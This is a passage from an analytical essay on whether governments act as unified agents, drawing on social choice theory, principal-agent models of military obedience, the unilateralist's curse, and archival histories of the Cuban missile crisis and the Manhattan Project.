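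List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They require the group's judgments to be complete (the group takes a position on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). They also require the procedure to handle any rational set of individual judgments, give every member equal weight, and apply the same rule to every question. No procedure can meet all these requirements if the questions include two separate claims, such as the two in the table, and the claim that both are true.

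A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements, and in the sabotage example, which one it gives up can determine whether the government attacks. If the agencies vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, the government attacks, even though two of the three agencies oppose it. If they vote only on the conclusion, the government doesn't attack. If one agency decides alone, the government does what that agency favors. The agencies could also talk until their views converge, if they can.

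Another solution is to require a larger majority. With three linked questions, List and Pettit's formula requires more than two-thirds, so all three agencies would have to agree. No answer in the table has unanimous support, so the government would hold no view on the rival, on sabotage or on what to do. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs this much agreement would usually get nothing done.

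A group can act as an agent if it has a procedure that keeps its judgments coherent over time, though the procedure will sometimes have to override what most members think on a particular question. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), which builds on List's work with Pettit, says that any agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. List counts companies, courts and even whole states as examples. In his view, power struggles inside a group don't disqualify it as long as an observer still needs to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall.

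This makes agency a weaker property than the unity many threat models need. A state could meet List's three conditions and still keep information from its own ministries or break its promises. To show that states are agents, List reasons that if the best social science can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, there is provisional reason to think it is one, and he cites theories of international relations that model states as rational actors. For the present purpose this argument is partly circular, because whether those theories are good enough is what is in dispute. List calls this premise partly empirical, so a state might count as an agent in decisions about war but not in decisions about dividing up computer chips.

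### When an agency obeys

Even a leader who makes every decision alone needs others to carry it out. In delegation, a principal, such as a president, gives a task to an agent that has its own interests and knows more about the task. Feaver (2003) applied this idea to the American armed forces in *Armed servants*, arguing that military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

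A bare version of this fits on one line. An agency gains b by deviating from its orders, the leader detects the deviation with probability m, and detection brings a penalty k. The agency complies if the expected penalty, m × k, is at least b. Suppose a cyber unit has orders to watch a rival's data centre but would like to plant malicious code there, which would be worth 2 to it in prestige and future budgets. If the penalty is 10, the unit complies only if m is at least 0.2. (This assumes that the unit keeps its gain when caught. If it loses the gain too, about 0.17 is enough.)

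Because m and k multiply, neither severe penalties nor close monitoring deters disobedience without the other. LibreTexts' *Principal Agent Problems* makes the same point about rewards and punishments in general. A leader's remaining option for securing obedience is to reduce b by appointing people who share the leader's goals, which Krasner thought presidents could do.

The penalty depends on politics as well as on the rules. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared two cases in which they saw little doubt that generals had been insubordinate. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, who had defied him during the Korean War. Colin Powell helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but served out his term. If civilians punish only half of the offenders they catch, the expected penalty in the example falls to 5 and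 m has to double to 0.4.

Secrecy lowers m by removing most of the people who might notice something. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes police patrols, in which Congress looks for violations itself, from fire alarms, in which it relies on outsiders to complain. Fire alarms take Congress little effort and can work well for an agency that regulates factories, for example. But people can't complain about a classified programme they have never heard of, so Congress has to rely almost entirely on patrols.

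The patrols may not understand what they find. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls national security AI a "double black box" because secrecy surrounds a system whose workings are themselves opaque (discussed in *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book, notes that security agencies do most of their AI work in classified settings. If an inspector has a 50% chance of seeing the records of a forbidden operation and a 30% chance of understanding them once seen, m is only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the cyber unit would go ahead.

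Legislators are not well placed to fix this. Ten years after the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Amy Zegart found that Congress's oversight of intelligence suffered from limited expertise and weak power over budgets. Limited expertise keeps m low, and weak budget power keeps k low.

Adding overseers can even weaken oversight. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* examines a model in which several legislative principals can each pay to monitor the same agency, but what one learns leaks to the others. Suppose an audit costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of two committees. The audit is worth doing because its combined value is 4, but neither committee will pay for it alone.

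A better fix is an inspector with security clearance, engineers on staff and sole responsibility for audits. Randomly auditing one operation in five would raise m to 0.2 if the auditors never missed a violation. If they caught only half of violations, they would have to audit two in five.

Nobody has measured b, m or k for a real AI agency, so the model predicts only the direction of the effect. More secrecy and harder technology should reduce obedience, other things being equal. The model also moves the unified-agent assumption from the state to the agency, which it treats as having one gain and one penalty. In practice a commander might gain the prestige while a technician takes the blame, and the technician may refuse.

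### How many have to agree

Obedience matters less if no agency can act without the others. Suppose five agencies can sabotage a foreign data centre, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has a probability p of 5% of wrongly favouring it. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the chance of an attack is about 23%, using the formula for the Polaris teams, 1 − (1 − p)^n with n = 5. If all five have to agree, the chance is p^n, or about one in three million.

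A fair comparison must also include cases where acting is right. In the table below, each agency has a 90% chance of recognising such a case.

| Who decides | Chance of acting when it is a mistake | Chance of acting when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | over 99.9% |
| One chosen agency | 5% | 90% |
| Majority of five | 0.1% | 99% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 59% |

The top row is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, every agent cares only about the common good and estimates the value of an action with some random error. Nobody is biased, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. If the action does 1 unit of harm and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. With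 four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept the secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

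One of their remedies suits agencies that can't share secrets, because it needs no communication. Each agent demands stronger evidence before acting, since its decision affects the outcome only if its estimate is the most optimistic. Suppose good and bad actions are equally common, and both the true values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. Two agents should then each act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. But each agent has to know roughly how many others could act, which is hard when programmes are secret.

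The other remedies are institutional. Agencies can pool their information, leave the decision to one of them, or vote. Majority voting comes close to the best possible result in Bostrom and colleagues' model and does well in the table too, but it also produced the cycle and the discursive dilemma. It works best on a single yes-or-no question. A government facing several options or linked questions may do better if one leader decides after hearing all five agencies.

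Requiring everyone to agree has the opposite fault, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and they mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must consent to a change. George Tsebelis, who developed the theory, argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart.

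Whether vetoes make AI safer therefore depends on what happens when the agencies disagree. If there are five agencies, any one of them can prevent a training run when all five must approve starting it, but can also keep a run going when all five must approve stopping it.

All of these figures assume that the agencies make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they read the same intelligence reports. Suppose that one time in ten all five adopt the same report's conclusion, which has the usual 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of a mistaken attack when any agency can act falls only slightly, from 23% to 21%. When all five must agree, it rises to 0.5%, about 16,000 times the chance under independence. Most of the calculated safety of requiring unanimous agreement can therefore depend on the assumption of independence.

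The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. In a secret AI project, an official who exposes a forbidden operation alerts others and raises m, while an official who launches an attack alone is the danger that m is supposed to control.

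These formulas depend on how many agencies are physically able to act, which may be more than the number with permission. A law that requires five signatures for a cyberattack has no direct effect on a sixth unit that has its own malware and doesn't seek approval. That unit will hold back only if it agrees with the policy or expects to be caught and punished.

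## The Cuban missile crisis in the archives

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. If states ever act as unified agents, they should have done so then, which is why Allison chose the case.

Most of the best evidence came out after Allison's first edition. Kennedy secretly recorded his meetings, and in late 1996 the Kennedy Library obtained the release of 17 hours of tape from October 1962. Soviet records followed in batches, the latest in May 2022, when Russia's defence ministry declassified its files on the crisis. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* introduces more than 30 of these documents in translation.

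### The course of the crisis

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had the idea of putting missiles in Cuba in May 1962. He expected the United States to invade Cuba, he had few missiles that could reach American territory, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey and Italy. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Morgan (2023) thinks the first two motives mattered most. Soviet planners proposed sending 60 missiles and about 44,000 troops. Their ships began to sail in July, and the first ballistic missiles reached Cuba on 9 September.

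On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the launch sites. Kennedy learned of the photographs two days later and spent most of a week secretly debating what to do with a hand-picked group of advisers, the Executive Committee or ExComm. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade on television. Khrushchev then wrote offering to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter, which arrived on the morning of Saturday 27 October, also asked for the removal of the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

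Saturday, 27 October 1962, was the most dangerous day of the crisis. A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo to the surface. That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. On Sunday Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would remove the missiles. Arguments over bombers, inspections and the remaining warheads lasted into late November.

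### What the leaders didn't hear

The Soviet plan depended on secrecy. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba in May disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July, General Igor Statsenko, whose division would operate them, flew over the proposed sites in a helicopter and saw that the palms were too sparse to hide them. His *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962), written after the crisis and held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, gives the measurements. A hectare held about 50 palms, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres across that covered one-sixteenth of the ground.

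*Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) uses the newly released records to trace what happened to the warning. Statsenko and his colleagues told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. General Issa Pliyev, the commander of all Soviet forces in Cuba, twice asked the General Staff in Moscow to let him move some of the sites, and it refused both times. It sensibly rejected some of the new sites because they lay under international air routes, but it rejected others because they didn't match its own directive. In June, Aleksei Dementyev, a Soviet military adviser in Cuba, had started to tell Khrushchev in person that U-2s would find the missiles, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, kicked him under the table.

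Khrushchev had heard the objection at least once, though. In May his deputy Anastas Mikoyan told him that Cuba's thin palm cover would not hide launchers, according to HistoryNet's review of Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. Khrushchev apparently did not hear it from officers who had gone and looked, but their word might not have changed his mind. He had made it so clear what he wanted to hear that his own minister used his foot to keep Khrushchev from hearing anything else, and a better reporting system would not have fixed that.

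Allison and Zelikow explained the exposed missiles by routine, because Soviet missile troops had never needed to camouflage launch sites at home and so didn't do it in Cuba. Radchenko and Zubok reject this and blame extreme centralisation and Biryuzov's carelessness, since the officers in Cuba saw the danger and tried to do something about it. Their correction is sound, but it doesn't refute Allison's organisational process model. Turning down a better site because it isn't in the directive is a nearly pure case of organisational routine, though it happened in Moscow rather than in the missile regiments.

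Moscow deliberately kept some of its own officials ignorant. It didn't tell Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, about the missiles, so when an American official raised the subject on 13 October, the ambassador denied in good faith that they were there. A government may deceive a rival more effectively if its own parts don't share information.

A dispute between agencies delayed the discovery of the missiles. An American U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and China shot down a Taiwanese one on 8 September. Two days later, a small group under McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suspended flights over the middle of Cuba. White House and State Department officials feared another incident, while analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to keep flying. Morgan writes that the pause lasted five weeks and began the day after the first missiles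 arrived. Four flights along the edge of the island found nothing. A direct flight might have found the first launch site as early as 15 September, which would have given Kennedy another month for diplomacy. But the dispute wasn't solely to blame, since cloud caused some of the delay and a single cautious leader could have made the same mistake.

The Americans also knew too little about the weapons an invasion would face. Besides the nuclear warheads for the ballistic missiles, Soviet ships had brought 104 for short-range weapons. Morgan says that American policymakers didn't know about these for 30 years, until a Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, mentioned them at a conference in Havana in 1992. But Kennedy had some warning, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* by Thomas Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government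 records declassified. On 26 October the CIA director, John McCone, showed Kennedy a photograph of a short-range launcher and raised the possibility of tactical nuclear weapons. The president's circle doesn't seem to have absorbed this, as Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, was still stunned to hear of the warheads in 1992.

Late information also produced the most famous scene of the crisis. On 24 October ExComm believed that Soviet ships had stopped at the last moment before reaching the blockade. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had just blinked. The journalist Michael Dobbs reconstructed the ships' positions in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) and found that the ones carrying missiles had turned back the day before on Khrushchev's orders. They were hundreds of miles away while Kennedy's advisers were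 still bracing for a clash.

### Orders that held and orders that didn't

Khrushchev's ban on nuclear weapons held too, at least on land. In September the Soviet military had drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use tactical missiles against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky declined to sign it. On the night of 22 October, the Soviet leaders decided that Pliyev could not use any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow. *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962) repeated the ban on 27 October ("Pavlov" was Pliyev's code name). No document yet found suggests that any commander in Cuba tried to evade it.

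The warheads for the ballistic missiles were stored in a depot 110 to 480 kilometres from the regiments, so preparing a launch would have taken 14 to 24 hours. On the night of 26 October, the most distant regiment moved its warheads to its launch area, which cut its preparation time from 24 hours to 10. Radchenko and Zubok attribute the decision to Statsenko. It broke no known order, but it removed more than half of the time Khrushchev would have had to change his mind after ordering a launch.

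Radchenko and Zubok are sure that the troops would have fired if Moscow had ordered it. They cite Statsenko's statement that his men were ready to carry out any order of the party and government. This is weak evidence, because a Soviet general could hardly have written anything else to his superiors, but nothing suggests that the troops would have refused.

Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire anti-aircraft missiles at U-2s, Morgan says, because he feared that the Americans would hit back. On 27 October a missile crew in eastern Cuba tracked a U-2 and called headquarters. Pliyev was out. His deputy, Lieutenant General Grechko, expected an invasion at any moment and didn't want the Americans to have the photographs, so he authorised the shot. It killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

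In *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, Malinovsky (1962) reported the shootdown to Khrushchev the next morning. He gave the plane's route and altitude and explained that a regiment had shot it down to keep the United States from getting pictures. He didn't mention that anyone had exceeded orders. That afternoon Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", and in the evening ordered him to ground his fighters, in addition to a ban on using the anti-aircraft missiles.

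It isn't clear how far the officers disobeyed orders. The air defence force had been ready since 1 October, but according to Statsenko it received permission to switch on its radar only on 26 October. Officers who had just been allowed to track American planes might easily have assumed that they could also fire at them. In the terms of the delegation model, Moscow was certain to detect the shot, but the penalty was only a mild telegram. Nobody lost his post, so the response was a poor way to deter officers from firing without authorisation.

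The other U-2 had gone to the far north to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The pilot, Charles Maultsby, lost his way and flew over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect him. Ground crews had loaded the missiles as part of a general alert, following standing procedure, and nobody in Washington had decided to send nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that Moscow could have taken the U-2's flight for the final preparation for an attack. Roger Hilsman, who then ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, remembered Kennedy remarking that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word.

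Scott Sagan collected more incidents of this type in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents with American nuclear weapons. On 26 October the Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from Vandenberg, in California, because the test was on the schedule, although crews had fitted other missiles there with nuclear warheads. The night before, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, had shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors and prepared to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida because they had confused a satellite with a simulated attack on a training tape.

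A few of Sagan's cases involved more initiative. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, sent his units an uncoded message about their raised alert, apparently without asking anyone in Washington. In Montana, crews hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service bypassed some safeguards, which may have allowed them to launch on their own. None of these people wanted a war. They were carrying out Kennedy's order for a high state of readiness, but in ways he had not imagined and would probably have forbidden.

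The best-known story of a military service disobeying a president is wrong. In *Essence of Decision*, Allison wrote that Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison inferred from incomplete data on ships' positions that the Navy had quietly left the line where it was. The political scientist Dan Caldwell checked Navy records in 1978 and found that the ships had taken up an arc about 500 nautical miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, as ordered.

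A second naval story is only partly true. In the film *Thirteen Days*, McNamara berates Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations (no relation to the pilot), over how his ships are running the blockade. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, was there and remembered Anderson losing his temper instead. McNamara asked a series of questions, and the admiral, with 15 or 20 officers lined up around him, told him that this was none of his business and that the Navy had known how to run blockades since the days of John Paul Jones. McNamara said little. On the way back he told Gilpatric that Anderson would not be reappointed, and from then on the admiral sent an officer to brief McNamara every half hour. The hostility was real, but McNamara got his information and the Navy carried out the blockade.

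### The submarines

The most serious problem of control was at sea. Four Soviet submarines had left Kola Bay, in the Arctic, on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo along with its ordinary ones. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the US Navy hunted the submarines without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes. When ships found a submarine, they dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Kennedy was uneasy about this, and McNamara assured him that the charges were harmless.

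John Peterson, a retired captain who had served on one of the destroyers, told a conference in 2002 that his shipmates found the signaling charges' small explosions frustrating, so they packed the charges into toilet-paper tubes. The tubes held the trigger in place until the cardboard fell apart deep in the water, next to the submarine. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on the submarine B-59, compared the effect to sitting in an oil drum while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached the submarine captains.

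Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, sailed in B-59. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), he recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and over 60°C near the diesel engines, with men fainting at their posts. Radio contact with headquarters was unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis mainly through snatches of American public broadcasts.

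What happened on B-59 on 27 October is still disputed. In the version that became famous in 2002, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had broken out and ordered his crew to arm the nuclear torpedo, but Arkhipov talked him out of it. "A guy named Arkhipov saved the world," Blanton said at the time, as quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Popular retellings often add a vote in which three officers had to agree and only Arkhipov refused.

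The National Security Archive (2022) now gives a different account. B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew low over it with searchlights on and fired past it. Savitsky, dazzled and convinced that he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still in the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to The American Scholar, Plokhy's book gives much the same account and adds that an American destroyer, the USS *Cony*, signalled an apology.

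None of the people who say Savitsky called for the torpedo witnessed that exchange. Orlov was inside the submarine, and Ryurik Ketov, who supplied the detail about the stairway in 2012, commanded a different one. Arkhipov was on the tower, but when he spoke in 1997 he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and did not mention his own role. He described an emergency dive only as something a captain could have ordered. It seems safe to say that Savitsky briefly thought he was under attack, and likely that he called for the torpedo. Whether he would have fired it is unknown. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded from interviews and Russian sources that conditions at sea might more than once have led commanders to consider using a nuclear torpedo.

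The lesson of the case depends on these details. If three officers had to consent, B-59 is an example of a safeguard that worked and that states could copy, but if a blocked stairway prevented the launch, it was only luck.

It is also unclear which rules governed the submarines' nuclear torpedoes. The instructions Arkhipov quoted allowed conventional weapons on orders from the Navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. Blanton says the captains had orders to use the nuclear torpedo if war broke out. Malinovsky's ban of 27 October covers missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft but doesn't mention torpedoes. It went to Pliyev, who commanded the forces in Cuba, while the submarines took orders from naval headquarters. Khrushchev controlled the weapons on the island fairly well, but he had much less control over the ones closest to the American fleet.

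American ships and planes wore down three of the four submarines until they had to surface. The unilateralist's curse also applies to captains. If each of the three had, say, a 3% chance of firing in error, the chance that at least one would do so was about 9%.

### Did each side want one thing?

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Several of them wanted an air strike at first, and so did he. He later came to favor a blockade, which would kill fewer people and give Khrushchev time to reflect. On 21 October he returned to the option of an air strike with General Walter Sweeney, who would have led it. Sweeney told him that even a large strike would destroy only about 90 to 95% of the missiles. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued for striking immediately. Asked what would follow, he said that the Soviets would destroy American missiles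 in Turkey and that the United States would then have to hit a base inside the Soviet Union. He hoped that cooler heads would prevail after that.

The split was widest on 27 October. Most of ExComm wanted to answer Khrushchev's first letter and ignore the second, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were pressing for an invasion. Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading away the obsolete American missiles in Turkey. He said on tape that it would be hard to justify a bloody invasion if a trade could have got the missiles out of Cuba. He had also said beforehand that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American planes would attack the site responsible, but he decided against an attack when they did shoot one down.

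This is strong evidence for Krasner's view that a president can overrule the people around him when he cares enough. On the most important question of the crisis, Kennedy took a minority position and got his way, rather than splitting the difference between his advisers as the governmental politics model might predict. But the advisers still shaped his options. The sociologist David Gibson, whose work Morgan summarises, studied how people in the recordings interrupted and steered one another. He found that the group settled on a blockade partly by no longer discussing its risks, such as having to bomb missiles that had become operational in the meantime.

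On the Soviet side, Khrushchev dominated. He wrote "agree" on the proposal of 24 May and had 15 other senior leaders sign it so that none of them could disown it later. Only Mikoyan had openly opposed it. When the plan went wrong, Khrushchev raged for two days and then began looking for a way out, and no faction stopped him.

Scholars now agree that Khrushchev wrote both of the letters sent in his name. The first was rambling and emotional, and the second was businesslike and asked for more. Between the two, he had apparently read a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that suggested trading the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba, and decided that he could get better terms. The Americans at the time, and historians for years afterwards, usually misattributed the second letter to hardliners in the Soviet leadership.

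That same afternoon, ExComm couldn't understand why Moscow would shoot down a plane while offering a deal. This time the explanation really was internal division, because a deputy commander 9,000 kilometres from Moscow had made the decision. Within a single day, observers had mistaken Khrushchev's change of mind for disunity and tried to explain the shootdown as Moscow's decision. This is a reason to doubt that analysts can infer factions in Beijing or Washington from contradictory behaviour.

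Divisions within a government can also be useful in bargaining. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962), Robert Kennedy told the ambassador that evening that the military was demanding that the president answer fire with fire. The claim was true, but it was also a good way to hurry Khrushchev, and a completely unified government would have had a reason to invent it.

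### The promises

At that meeting Robert Kennedy offered to remove the Jupiters from Turkey within four or five months, on condition that the Soviets kept it secret. The president had told only a few of his closest advisers and had sworn them to secrecy. The rest of ExComm, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, thought he had offered only a promise not to invade Cuba.

The government then spent years denying the deal. Rusk cabled American ambassadors that none existed, and McNamara told Congress the same. When Khrushchev sent a letter that put the bargain in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back and told Dobrynin that such a document could irreparably harm his own career. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) recounts how the president's aides let the blame for suggesting a trade fall on Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter,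 removed an explicit reference to the deal when he edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, and admitted it only in 1989.

The secret promise was nevertheless kept, and the last Jupiter missiles left Turkey in April 1963. Most of the American government had never heard of it, so it bound only the handful of men who could give the necessary orders and who stayed in office long enough. If Kennedy had died in November 1962 instead of a year later, Johnson would have inherited a commitment he didn't know about, and Khrushchev could not have proved that it existed without breaking his side of the bargain. A secret promise between leaders can work if it takes months to carry out, but an agreement not to build something for decades would need far more people to know about it.

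The public half of the bargain, the US pledge not to invade Cuba, was harder to keep. The CIA had been running a sabotage campaign against Cuba, Operation Mongoose, and had sent teams to the island in October. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis, later wrote that one of them blew up a Cuban industrial plant on 8 November, while Washington and Moscow were still working out the terms of the settlement. Sabotage is not an invasion, but the Cubans could understandably have seen little difference.

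Khrushchev's promise depended on Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, whom neither side had consulted and who was furious. On 27 October Castro had urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, which helped to convince Khrushchev that he had to settle quickly. The Soviets at first still planned to leave their tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba and train Cubans to use them. The Americans hadn't asked for their removal because they didn't know the weapons were there. Khrushchev sent Mikoyan to Havana to negotiate, and after three weeks of Castro's anger Mikoyan decided that leaving the weapons was too risky. On 22 November he told Castro that Soviet law forbade their transfer. Blanton relates that no such law existed, so Mikoyan cabled Moscow to suggest that his colleagues pass one quickly. He had improvised the policy before he had the authority to do so, and it probably made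 the world safer.

### How far one crisis can carry an argument

The crisis shows that a government's leaders can be united while some of their subordinates act without authorisation. This refutes any threat model that depends on every part of a state doing what its leader intends. It doesn't establish how often subordinates decide the outcome, and in October 1962 the effects of their actions were mixed. The unauthorised shot at the U-2 could have started a war, but it also frightened both leaders into settling faster. Khrushchev had already offered terms by then, so it is hard to say how much difference the fright made.

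The surviving records also make the leaders look better. Kennedy's recordings survive, and he knew the machine was running. The Joint Chiefs recorded their own meetings for years, but in 1974, after the Supreme Court ruled that Nixon had to hand over his Watergate tapes, they ordered the whole collection destroyed. Only 31 pages of notes remain from the crisis period. Most files of the Soviet General Staff and intelligence services are still closed. Historians therefore know much more about what Kennedy thought of his generals than about what the generals said among themselves.

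New documents can also be wrong. Statsenko's report is careful in its arithmetic about palm trees, but one passage wrongly credits the Cuban army with shooting down the U-2 and lists the loss of an American F-106 fighter, which never happened. Blanton, who has spent decades getting such papers released, compares Allison's explanations to the Jupiter missiles, still powerful but not something anyone would want to deploy. That seems a bit harsh on the models, which never depended on the blockade story alone, but Allison took several of his best illustrations from accounts that later evidence contradicted.

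A single case is also a poor basis for estimating the odds of war. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, and Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, holds that nothing historians have found since has made it look smaller. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of such a crisis ending in war at one in three and another puts it at one in a hundred. The first gives a peaceful ending a 67% chance and the second gives it 99%, so the peaceful outcome favours the second analyst by only about three to two. Further research on the crisis can reveal more ways in which war might have started, but it can't increase the number of cases.

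## Rival agencies in earlier weapons, technology and intelligence programmes

The missile crisis was over in weeks, and two leaders gave it their full attention during the worst of it. Weapons programmes last for years while leaders mostly think about other things, so quarrels between agencies have more time to do harm or good. The six cases here range from a project with one powerful boss to agencies that barely spoke to each other, and some of them went well.

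### One boss and many compartments

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came closer to being a unified agent than any other large American weapons programme. Army Colonel Leslie Groves took charge of it on 17 September 1942, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico just under 34 months later. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending by Groves and his staff at about $2.2 billion. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's breakdown, about 80% of the money went on plants to make bomb material and only 4% on Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the weapon.

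Although Groves alone was in charge, he funded several ways of producing bomb material at once, and a supply of heavy water in case graphite didn't work in the reactors. This duplication didn't amount to rivalry, because he funded every option and could close any of them.

Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, let people know only what their own jobs required, and this had drawbacks. The Navy had been enriching uranium by a simple method called thermal diffusion, but the project had shut the Navy out. Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, learned only in spring 1944 how far the Navy's work had progressed. Groves then had a thermal diffusion plant running within months, and later wrote that he would have built it much sooner if he had seen the method's possibilities.

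The rule also caused a safety problem. Workers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, didn't know what enriched uranium was for and were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed this on a visit. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger, and he remembered having to insist that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved.

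Very few politicians knew about the project. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the plants under Groves, recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* that only three members of the House and three senators knew the secret until 1945. Harry Truman started asking questions as a senator in 1943, but the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. He got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. By then, despite the project's compartmentalisation, Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist authorised to see the design, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for years.

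Nobody on the Manhattan Project had the job of asking whether to stop. The project began out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that there wasn't one, but the work went on as before. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because of this finding.

### Two missiles and a submarine

The American armed services spent the next decade arguing about who would own the new weapons. In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, met the Joint Chiefs at Key West, in Florida, and asked them who would do what with what. Their agreement divided up the main tasks but didn't end the quarrels, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Missiles were especially awkward because nobody could agree what they were. An Army general had argued in 1946 that they were basically rockets, and that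 the air force had a doubtful claim to them because its business was pilots. (The story comes from an Air Force history published by the U.S. Department of Defense.)

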